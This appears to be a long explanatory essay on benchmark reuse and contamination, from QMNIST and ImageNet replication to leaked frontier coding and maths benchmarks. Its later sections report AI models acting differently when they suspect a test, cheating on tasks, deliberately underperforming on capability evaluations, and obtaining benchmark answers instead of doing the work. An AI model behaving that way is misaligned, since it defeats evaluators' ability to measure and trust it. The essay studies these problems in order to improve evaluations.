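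They also found that a rounding error had left the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre. Systems trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the MNIST test. So researchers who improved their scores were partly fitting their systems to an offset that came from 1994 software and would not appear in digits from real forms.

The reconstruction, QMNIST, is very close to the original. Yadav and Bottou tuned it using only training images, then checked it with LeNet-5, a neural network from the 1990s. LeNet-5 misclassified 0.82 per cent of the original test digits and 0.81 per cent of the reconstructed versions. Poor reconstruction is therefore unlikely to explain a much larger difference on the other 50,000 digits.

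The table shows results for ten systems trained on the original MNIST training set. The support vector machine classifies digits by drawing boundaries between them, and the simple neural network has one hidden layer of 800 units. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are later image-recognition networks. Entries A to D come from an online challenge to get the best possible MNIST score.

| System | Published 10,000 digits (% wrong) | Recovered 50,000 digits (% wrong) | Increase (points) |
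|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2.95 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| Simple neural network | 1.61 | 2.02 | 0.41 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 | 0.33 |
| Challenge entry B | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| Challenge entry D | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Challenge entry C | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Challenge entry A | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

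Every system did worse on the recovered digits, but the ranking hardly changed. Of the 45 pairs of systems, 43 stayed in the same order. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 changed places, as did LeNet-5 and entry B. In both cases, the old scores had differed by only 4 mistakes in 10,000.

The published test digits were also reliable for choosing settings. For nearest neighbour and the support vector machine, the settings that worked best on the published digits also worked best on the recovered ones. For the simple neural network, the best number of hidden units was 700 on the published digits and 1,100 on the recovered ones, but anything from 300 to 1,100 worked about equally well on both.

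### Why the rankings held up

Yadav and Bottou attribute this stability to paired comparison. When two systems read the same digits, an unusually easy sample helps both, so the comparison depends on the digits that only one got wrong. In their example, two systems make 200 and 170 errors. Only the weaker system misreads 40 of the digits, and only the stronger one misreads another 10. To be convincing, the gap of 30 errors must be at least z × √50, where 50 is the number of digits that only one system misread and z is about 1.7 for a single comparison.

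Researchers who make many comparisons will find some gaps that look convincing only by luck, so they need a higher z. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the acceptable 5 per cent risk of a false result by the number of comparisons. In this example, the gap of 30 remains convincing as long as z is no higher than 30/√50, or about 4.24, which allows up to 4,545 comparisons.

The same correction affects the error rates themselves much more. After 50 experiments, the margin around the first system's 2 per cent is already about 0.5 percentage points either way, too wide to separate it from the second system's 1.7 per cent. Reuse can therefore make individual scores unreliable long before it makes the ranking unreliable.

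The correction behind the figure of 4,545 assumes that researchers choose all their comparisons before seeing any results, but people working on MNIST read each other's papers and built on whatever had scored well. The figure therefore shouldn't be taken as the number of experiments that could be run on MNIST before its results became unreliable. Yadav and Bottou acknowledge that dropping the assumption requires more complicated theory. A convincing gap between two classifiers on these digits also doesn't guarantee that they would rank the same way on digits from different writers.

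The formula helps explain why the order flipped within two pairs. VGG-11 made 37 mistakes on the old digits and ResNet-18 made 41. If they had 20 mistakes in common, the gap would have to be at least 11 to be convincing, so a gap of 4 is almost no evidence of which is better. LeNet-5 and entry B were just as close on the old digits. On the recovered digits, they made about 540 and 485 mistakes. That gap of 55 would just pass the test for a single comparison, even if they had no mistakes in common. So entry B probably is better, and the old test set was too small to show it.

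The ranking was little help to a buyer with a fixed error limit. With a limit of 1 per cent, the buyer would have approved LeNet-5 on the published digits and rejected it on the recovered ones, even though the same two groups of people had written both sets.

### Did reuse cause the gap?

Yadav and Bottou conclude that "testing set rot" exists but is far less severe than people feared. They have good evidence that it isn't severe. The largest increase in the table is 0.41 points, while Grother's classifier did 5.1 points worse when trained on Census workers' digits and tested on students'. The evidence that reuse caused any of the increase is much weaker.

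All ten systems do worse on the recovered digits, but their old scores all come from the same 10,000 digits, so they are not ten separate pieces of evidence. If that sample happened to be easy, every system would do worse on other digits, even if nobody had tuned a system to the test. Yadav and Bottou argue that they had tight control over this risk, because MNIST's makers took the published digits from the same larger set as the recovered ones. Their argument is reasonable for the students' digits, which seem to be a random selection, but less convincing for the Census workers' digits, which all came from 48 people who were next to each other in the files.

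Nearest neighbour is a useful check because it has little to tune. The main setting is the number of neighbours that vote, and the best number was the same for the old and new digits. Its error rate still rose from 2.95 to 3.19 per cent. In Grother's experiment, the error rate typically varied by 0.3 points from one block of 50 Census workers to another. Census workers wrote half the MNIST test, so replacing those 48 workers with others could easily move the overall score by 0.15 points. Chance differences among the students' digits could move it by about as much, so a rise of 0.24 points is unremarkable.

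The results for the other systems don't fit the reuse explanation well either. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 were built to recognise photographs, so years of MNIST scores can have had little influence on their design. But VGG-11 had the largest proportional increase in the table, with 43 per cent more errors on the recovered digits. Entries from the online challenge, where the goal was a good MNIST score, had increases of only 13 to 33 per cent. If reuse were the main cause, the challenge entries would probably have had the largest increases.

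One result does fit the reuse explanation. Nearest neighbour's errors rose by only 8 per cent, the smallest proportional increase, as one would expect if tuning had made the other systems' earlier scores look too good. But the same thing would happen if the old sample just contained too few difficult digits. Another 20 errors in every 10,000 digits is an increase of about 7 per cent for a system that already makes 295, but more than 50 per cent for one that makes 37.

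Judging by the size of each group, students wrote half of the published test digits and about 49 per cent of the recovered ones, so the share of students doesn't explain why the published digits were easier. The 48 Census workers may have been unusually neat, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. For it to account for the full 0.26-point rise in LeNet-5's overall error rate, the error rate on the other Census workers' digits would have to be about half a point higher, which is a lot for such clean printing. Luck with the students' digits and some tuning to the test may also have contributed.

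Researchers could settle much of this with data that is already public. They could draw many new test sets the way the old one was drawn, each with about 5,000 random digits from the students and 5,000 consecutive digits from Census workers, and score one fixed system on all of them. If one set in ten turned out as easy as the MNIST test, reuse would not be needed to explain the extra errors. If only one in a thousand did, luck would be a poor explanation. Scoring the students' and Census workers' digits separately would also show which group the extra errors came from.

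### The same question for photographs and contests

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had already asked this about photographs in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They made a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. These drops are far larger than any in the QMNIST results, but the ranking of models again stayed much the same.

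A gain on the old photographs usually came with an even larger gain on the new ones. If tuning to the old photographs had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had benefited from the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder. Yadav and Bottou point out that Recht's team couldn't be sure how closely the new photographs matched the old, which is why the lost MNIST digits were so valuable.

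In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a specific reason why the new photographs might be harder. Recht's team had shown each candidate photograph to about ten people and asked whether it matched its label, then used the share who said yes to choose photographs that seemed as clear as the originals.

With so few people, that share is partly luck. If only 70 per cent of people would accept an unclear photograph's label, nine out of a group of ten will still sometimes accept it. In a pool with many unclear photographs, quite a few of those that score nine out of ten will have done so by luck. The new test set will then be harder than it appears, even if it was built carefully. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that correcting for this bias left only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Reuse could account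 for some of that remainder, but so could other differences between the photographs.

Machine-learning contests avoid having to build a matching test set years later. On Kaggle, a website that hosts these contests, organisers usually split the test data into two parts at the start. Contestants can see their scores on one part throughout the contest, and their scores on the other decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores across more than 100 contests and found little sign of serious overfitting to the part with visible scores.

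This is probably the best of the three comparisons for separating the effect of reuse from that of a change in the data, because the visible and hidden parts usually come from the same source. But contests last months rather than decades, and contestants have a good reason not to tune too closely to the visible part, since the hidden part decides the prize. MNIST had no hidden part after its makers lost the other 50,000 test digits, and anyone could download the answers to the rest. Researchers could at least leave the test digits out of their training data, which is much harder to do for a language model trained on a large share of the web.

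## Reused and leaked tests in frontier evaluation

A developer can accidentally train a language model on test questions. Popular benchmarks are on public websites, people copy and discuss them, and the copies end up in the web text that developers use for training. The presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data is called contamination. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that one public collection of web text contained 27.7 per cent of the entries in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and 16.2 per cent of those in its successor, MMLU-Pro.

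### Three ways to inflate a score

Contamination is one of three common ways to get a misleadingly high score. A developer can also test many versions of a system on the same items and keep the best, or train a model on tasks that closely imitate the test without using any of its items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls training on the test items "benchleaking" and optimising for a test without using its items "benchmaxxing".

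MNIST mainly shows the effect of picking the best version, and the QMNIST results suggest that this effect was small. These results provide little evidence about the other two problems.

Training on imitations is the hardest of these practices to judge, because it can teach a real skill. Small changes to the test can help show whether it has. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an experiment in which two other researchers altered the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8 per cent on the original tasks to 68.0 on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5. These drops suggest overfitting, though the altered tasks may be harder. Testing a model that had never trained on anything like DeepSWE would help settle the question.

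Contamination can leave more direct evidence. One task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. Its hidden tests check that each voice stays within a range that the instructions don't mention. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the list included all four ranges. In ordinary attempts, hidden rules appeared in its output on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, and a capable model might guess some of the rules, so the counts don't prove that all nine tasks had leaked.

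### Small tests and lucky versions

Picking the best of many versions inflates the score more on a small test. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good versions of a model, each of which would solve half of all tasks of some kind. On a test of 100 tasks, the standard error of each score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

The standard error is 5 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average score about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, or about 59 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other test sizes.

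| Tasks in the test | Standard error (points) | Average best score of 20 versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 67 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 59 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 51 |

In practice, all 20 versions are tested on the same tasks and mostly fail the same ones, so their scores are correlated. If the correlation is r, the gain from picking the best score is multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.75, the best score on 100 tasks would average about 55 per cent instead of 59.

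Testing every version on the same tasks makes it harder to pick a lucky one, but the test as a whole can still be unusually easy or hard for all the versions. Repeating the test doesn't remove that risk. According to Epoch AI, the DeepSWE leaderboard runs each model four times on all 113 tasks. This averages out luck in individual attempts, but not luck in which tasks the makers wrote.

### Private tries on a public leaderboard

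*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found companies doing something similar on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. The study covered 243 models and 2 million of these comparisons.

The Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only their best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, keeping the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of contests.

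If the versions differ in quality, some of the gain from choosing the best one is real. A company that tests 27 versions and releases the winner has improved its product, although the winning score is probably a little too high. But Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

The companies that tested the most also received more of the Arena's data, which they could use to train on similar prompts. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

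Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they disclose this. They recommend limiting private tests and permanently publishing every score. If the number of attempts were public, readers could at least estimate how much luck had contributed to the winning score.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had both contaminated tasks and faulty tests. Each task comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. To make the benchmark, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. It published these tasks in August 2024, and developers soon routinely reported new models' scores on them.

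In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description didn't mention. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and the remaining 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults.

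The audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with. It found errors in 59.4 per cent of them, or 82 tasks, which is 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500. There may be other faulty tasks among those not audited. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84 per cent, and the best models were already close to that.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies on every task, for up to 15 turns each. Each model could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one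 task when given only the task's ID.

This is strong evidence of contamination, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered or how many points this added to its score. Contamination also helps models pass the benchmark's faulty tests, which lower the scores of models that haven't seen the answers. A model that remembers the name "get_annotation" can pass a test that an equally good programmer would fail without knowing the name. The rise from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent could reflect better programming, better recall or both.

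Epoch AI earlier described the error rate of SWE-bench Verified as relatively low. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the earlier estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of tasks have errors, which OpenAI's audit suggests is too low. Epoch also reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when it improved its tools and testing environments and changed its token limits. Epoch blocks internet access during the test and deletes each project's later history, because a model could otherwise look up the human fix.

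OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Some of these had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass.

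### Measuring familiarity with new problems

To find out how many points familiarity adds, testers need new problems that are as hard as the old ones. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made such problems for several mathematics benchmarks, including two years of AIME, an American high-school competition. A language model turned each original problem into a program that could vary the problem's numbers, names and wording and calculate the new answer. Each program also had to give the right answer to the original problem. Six expert auditors checked and accepted all 220 items from the harder benchmarks. Sixteen models then attempted each original and new problem five times.

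| Benchmark | Original problems (% correct) | New problems (% correct) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy, widely circulated) | 94.85 | 95.20 | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less circulated) | 58.34 | 57.30 | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 (hard, widely circulated) | 79.21 | 72.13 | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 (hard, in circulation longer) | 84.46 | 70.25 | −14.21 |

All 16 models scored lower on the new versions of both AIME sets. The drop was about twice as large for 2024 as for 2025, even when two other language models wrote the variants. This pattern fits well with the models being familiar with the original questions, since the same process barely changed scores on the other two benchmarks.

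The 16 drops are weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be, because all the models attempted variants of the same 30 problems from each year. Cheng and colleagues' margin of 2.8 points for AIME 2024 accounts for differences between models but not for luck in the choice of problems. Competition writers also choose numbers that make a solution work out neatly, and changing them can make the solution messier. Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a competition held after all the models' training had ended. If the models still did worse on the variants, familiarity with the original problems couldn't be the reason.

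Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, kept the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but disguised the code by renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting some passages without changing what they did. Four models' scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points, mostly because of the new names. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, fell from 46.8 to 35.6 per cent.

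To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, they also tried it on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27 per cent with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise didn't add difficulty, but a drop proportional to the one on the older tasks would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could have hidden it. Some of the points lost on the older tasks also reflect useful knowledge, because knowing the names in a popular project helps programmers in real work.

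### Why a stable ranking isn't enough

Contamination may change a ranking very little. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the rankings of 47 models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect leaks. One of the models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions fell 17 places when scored on paraphrases.

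Even large leaks can leave rankings intact if every model has seen the questions to about the same extent, because all the scores rise together. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that their method can't detect a leak that all the models share equally. Their data also come from a 2024 study of models that are now old, and newer results are less reassuring. For instance, GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth on Cheng and colleagues' new AIME 2024 problems.

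*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a larger change among four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. After answering one problem from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited the next ones in order, including the typo "examble". It reproduced 96.3 per cent of HumanEval and 80.1 per cent of GSM8K. When the researchers marked every recited item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first place to last.

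Marking those items wrong is harsh, because the model might have solved many of them anyway. Its GSM8K score fell from 91.21 to 17.21 per cent, but it had recited all but 19.9 per cent of the questions. On those remaining questions it was right about 86 per cent of the time:

17.21 / 19.9 ≈ 0.86

It may have memorised some of those too, but last place is still closer to a worst case than to a fair estimate of its ability.

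Even a perfectly stable ranking can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In an invented example, model A can solve 45 per cent of a certain kind of task and model B can solve 38 per cent. Both have trained on leaked items, which adds 8 points to each score, so they get 53 and 46 per cent. A buyer who wants the better model is still right to choose A. But if a company has set a threshold of 50 per cent, A appears to have crossed it when it hasn't.

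In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a score inflated by leaked items is a false alarm. The company may delay the release or add filters that get in the way of legitimate researchers. This is usually safer than missing a real danger, but frequent false alarms could lead staff to dismiss a real alarm as contamination. Some of the danger may also be real. If the leaked items include instructions for a hazardous procedure, a model that has memorised them can pass them on, even though its score is a misleading guide to how it would do on other tasks.

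Now suppose the test is an alignment evaluation, and a model must behave as intended in 50 per cent of difficult situations to pass. A real requirement would probably be much stricter, but the arithmetic is the same. The model behaves as intended in only 45 per cent of such situations but scores 53 per cent, so the developer is falsely reassured and may give it more freedom than it should have.

Marking every leaked item wrong is a cautious correction in an alignment evaluation, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation it could push a capable model's score below the threshold for concern. Choosing between versions can also understate capability, even without a leak. If a developer tests 20 equally capable versions on 100 dangerous tasks and releases the one with the lowest score, a true success rate of 50 per cent will look like about 41 per cent on average, assuming independent errors.

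Testers can rely on a ranking if they know that leaks helped all the models about equally, but to decide whether a model's score crosses a threshold, they need to know how much the leaks added. This is why OpenAI's coding audits matter for safety. The company uses capability scores in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases.

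### What each remedy costs

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark makers keep a held-out set of test items private so that nobody can train or tune on them. If the public and private items are equally hard, a model that does much better on the public ones has probably benefited from a leak.

The held-out set has to be fairly large. With scores near 50 per cent, an 8-point gap stands out from chance only if there are at least 150 private tasks, even if the public score is exact:

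(1.96 × 50 / 8)² ≈ 150

Keeping test items secret also makes mistakes in them harder to find, because fewer people can check them. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the items may not stay secret after the first test.

Fresh items avoid some of these problems but take work. Cheng and colleagues' method costs about $11 per AIME problem, needs experts' time, and works only when a program can calculate the answer. DeepSWE's makers wrote their 113 tasks from scratch. A simulated company network can take months to build, so testers can't replace one for every new model. Fresh items may also be harder or easier than the old ones, in which case a 50 per cent threshold set on the old test may need to change.

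Testers can also give developers less feedback. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a formal way to do this in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). A developer works on a training set and checks results through a program, which alone has access to a held-out set. The program compares each result on both sets. If the two figures roughly agree, it returns only the training figure, which the developer already knew. If they differ too much, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and deducts one from a limited allowance of such answers. The developer can make many more checks this way, because most reveal very little about the held-out items.

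The method needs a training set and a held-out set of the same kind, and the held-out set must be large enough that the noise doesn't obscure the result. It therefore suits a collection like MNIST better than a test of 100 hacking tasks. When a decision depends on a threshold, a simpler option is to tell the developer only whether the model crossed it. But this withholds the detailed feedback that helps developers find faults, as NIST's graphs did for CGK in 1994. Limiting feedback also does nothing about items that have already leaked into training data.

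Retiring a test stops people from relying on a score that is no longer informative, but it also interrupts the record of progress. The replacement may be no better, as OpenAI found with SWE-Bench Pro. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail containing known faults, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Someone would have to repeat the checks as new models came out, but readers could see when a test was becoming less informative.

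A leaked test can still be useful when a model does badly on it. If a model fails a dangerous-capability evaluation even after training on the answers, and the testers have tried hard to get its best performance, the failure is at least as reassuring as it would be on a fresh test. Similarly, a model that misbehaves in an alignment evaluation it has trained on gives its developer a clear reason to worry. Testers could therefore use some old tests as a first check and save fresh items for models that pass the old dangerous-capability tests or behave well in the old alignment tests.

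## When the model can recognise the test

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the model was trying to pass. NIST never had to worry about this, because Grother's classifier would have treated an image from a real census form exactly like one from the test. Its error rate in use could differ from its test score only by chance or because the handwriting was different.

A frontier model may work out that it is in a test and behave differently as a result. Researchers call the ability to tell evaluation awareness, and it adds a third source of error:

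gap between test and real use = chance + different cases + the model's beliefs about being in a test

More test items reduce only the first of these. A million test conversations would show very precisely how a model behaves in tests.

The model doesn't have to be very good at spotting tests for this to matter. Suppose a model cheats on 5 per cent of the tasks it takes for real work and never cheats when it suspects a test. It guesses correctly 80 per cent of the time, both in tests and in real use. Its cheating rates are then:

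in tests: 0.2 × 5% = 1%

in real use: 0.8 × 5% = 4%

The test understates the problem by a factor of four, even though the model guesses wrong one time in five.

### How well models tell tests from real use

In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked nine frontier models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method and applied it to 12 models. It uses 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, such as public chats and coding sessions. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions, for instance whether the person seems to have a genuine need. The model's score for the transcript is the share of its answers that point to a test.

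The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Anthropic's lowest scorer, Haiku 4.5, was also its small model, so size may explain part of that family's improvement.

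As with the digits, the result depended partly on the source of the samples. Every model that judged the transcripts rated real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than real sessions with other assistants. The assistant's identity accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the real transcripts' scores. Li and colleagues devised a correction for this, but the figures from 0.76 to 0.89 don't include it, so small differences between models mean little. The real transcripts also came from public sources and may not resemble a company's private traffic.

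Li and colleagues measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked. They treat the result as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, because a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to work it out on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

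### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers look for this by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that activations distinguished tests from real use even though nobody had trained the model to do so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same in all six models it examined, but the strength of the internal distinction didn't predict how often a model said it was being tested.

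Counting how often a model says it is in a test therefore gives at best a lower limit on how often it notices. Li and colleagues cite the system card, a report that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5. During training, the share of cases in which the model said it suspected a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent. The model may have noticed more tests, or it may only have mentioned them more often.

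Anthropic's later system cards also use evidence from the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with tools for reading these states reviews each transcript from an automated behaviour audit. A judge then rates the evidence from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the model's belief that it was being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

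This comes closer to measuring action than counting remarks does. But cheema rightly objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The belief might have made Mythos 5.2 more careful in most of those transcripts, or more careless, or affected only minor choices. The 43 per cent figure therefore doesn't show whether the audit's other results are too favourable, or by how much.

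### Changing what the model believes

Testers can measure the effect by keeping the task the same and changing what the model believes about it. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of this kind, using a task designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a line stating that the task belonged to "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent.

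These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. They also cover only one task, and other wordings may have less effect, because peralice chose the line that had been most revealing in an earlier experiment. A further check was consistent with these results, though. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the other tasks that peralice's group had built as traps, but it exploited flaws in a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that nobody had designed as a trap.

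Results from OpenAI's researchers look quite different. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

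Hsu and Arnesen then changed the instructions. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect purposes moved the success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real work.

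The two findings may be compatible, because models may respond mainly to hints about what the tester wants, and much less to the bare fact of a test. The line in peralice's experiment said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which strongly hints at its purpose. But the experiments used different companies' models and different tasks, so this is only a plausible reading.

Researchers can also change a model's activations directly, a method called steering:

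h′ = h + λv

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the network, v is the direction that separates tests from real use, and λ sets how hard to push. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) applied this to an open model with 8 billion parameters and gave it 200 harmful requests. The model complied with about 15 more of them when pushed towards "test" and about 15 fewer when pushed towards "real use". Pushes in random directions had no effect, which is good evidence that the direction v mattered.

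The model was therefore less safe when its activations indicated a test, the opposite of what one would expect from a model trying to look safe to testers. It may have learned that nobody gets hurt in a test. A frontier model could respond differently, as Fable 5.2 apparently did, so testers can't apply a standard correction, such as adding a few points to every model's rate of misbehaviour. They have to measure the effect for each model, and preferably for each kind of task.

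Such experiments need careful wording. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that researchers had given a habit of producing a marker in tests. Telling the model that a scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also evaluate a deployed model. A tester who relied on the second wording would probably underestimate how much the model's belief that it was being tested affected its behaviour.

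### Scores that are too low

The organisers of the First Conference had to worry about scores that were too high, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation the greater worry is a score that is too low. This can happen because the developer does not try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging. A model might sandbag if it had learned that a high score leads to restrictions or further training.

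Weak elicitation produces the same low score without any intent on the model's part. Suppose a model solves 35 of 100 network-security tasks when it could solve 60. Its tools may have kept failing, its token budget may have run out, or it may have recognised a test of dangerous abilities and held back. Better tools and a bigger budget would help with the first two problems but might do nothing if the model was holding back.

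Comparing conditions can help to separate the two. Testers could give the model each task twice, once described as routine maintenance and once as a test of dangerous abilities, with the same tools and budget. Say that the model solves 30 tasks only under the routine description and 5 only under the other. The rule that Yadav and Bottou give for comparing two classifiers on the same digits works here too:

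30 − 5 = 25, which is well above 1.7 × √(30 + 5) ≈ 10

The description clearly affects the score. Faulty tools wouldn't explain this, because they would hinder the model equally under both descriptions. Open refusals might explain it, so testers should count them separately or use a version of the model without safeguards. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which models did worse on tests that seemed to be about safety than on ones that seemed to be about capability.

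This check misses sandbagging if the model recognises both versions as tests and holds back on both, because its scores will then match. It is therefore better at confirming sandbagging than at ruling it out.

Further training is a more direct remedy. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested it on "password-locked" models, which had been trained to perform well only when the prompt contained a certain password. After training on a single correct demonstration of the same kind of task, every model performed at its full level. One example is far too little to teach a difficult skill from scratch, so the models must have had the ability already.

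The same researchers also tried using a sudden improvement as a sign of sandbagging. This worked only moderately well and risked false alarms, since an honest model that had misunderstood the required format could also improve sharply after one example.

The false alarms hardly matter when a developer is checking a model against a capability threshold. If the model solves 35 tasks before training and 60 after, the developer should compare 60 with the threshold, whatever the reason for the difference. The reason does matter when the developer decides how far to trust the model, because deliberate underperformance on one test is grounds to doubt its other results, including those on alignment, while bad formatting is not.

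Training may be less effective on a real sandbagging model because, as the researchers point out, a password lock may be easier to undo than a decision the model reaches by reasoning about its situation. The method also requires correct demonstrations, which may not exist for open-ended tasks. For instance, a tester may have no example of a successful attack on a new simulated network, and can't easily write one if the network was built to have no known way in.

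Developers have started to report on the problem. The chemical and biological risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

### Models that aim at the grader

Recognising a test can also raise a score. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the benchmark and obtained its answers instead of doing the research. On a test of dangerous abilities, this would cause a false alarm about the tested skill, though the model would have shown a different skill that may also be worrying.

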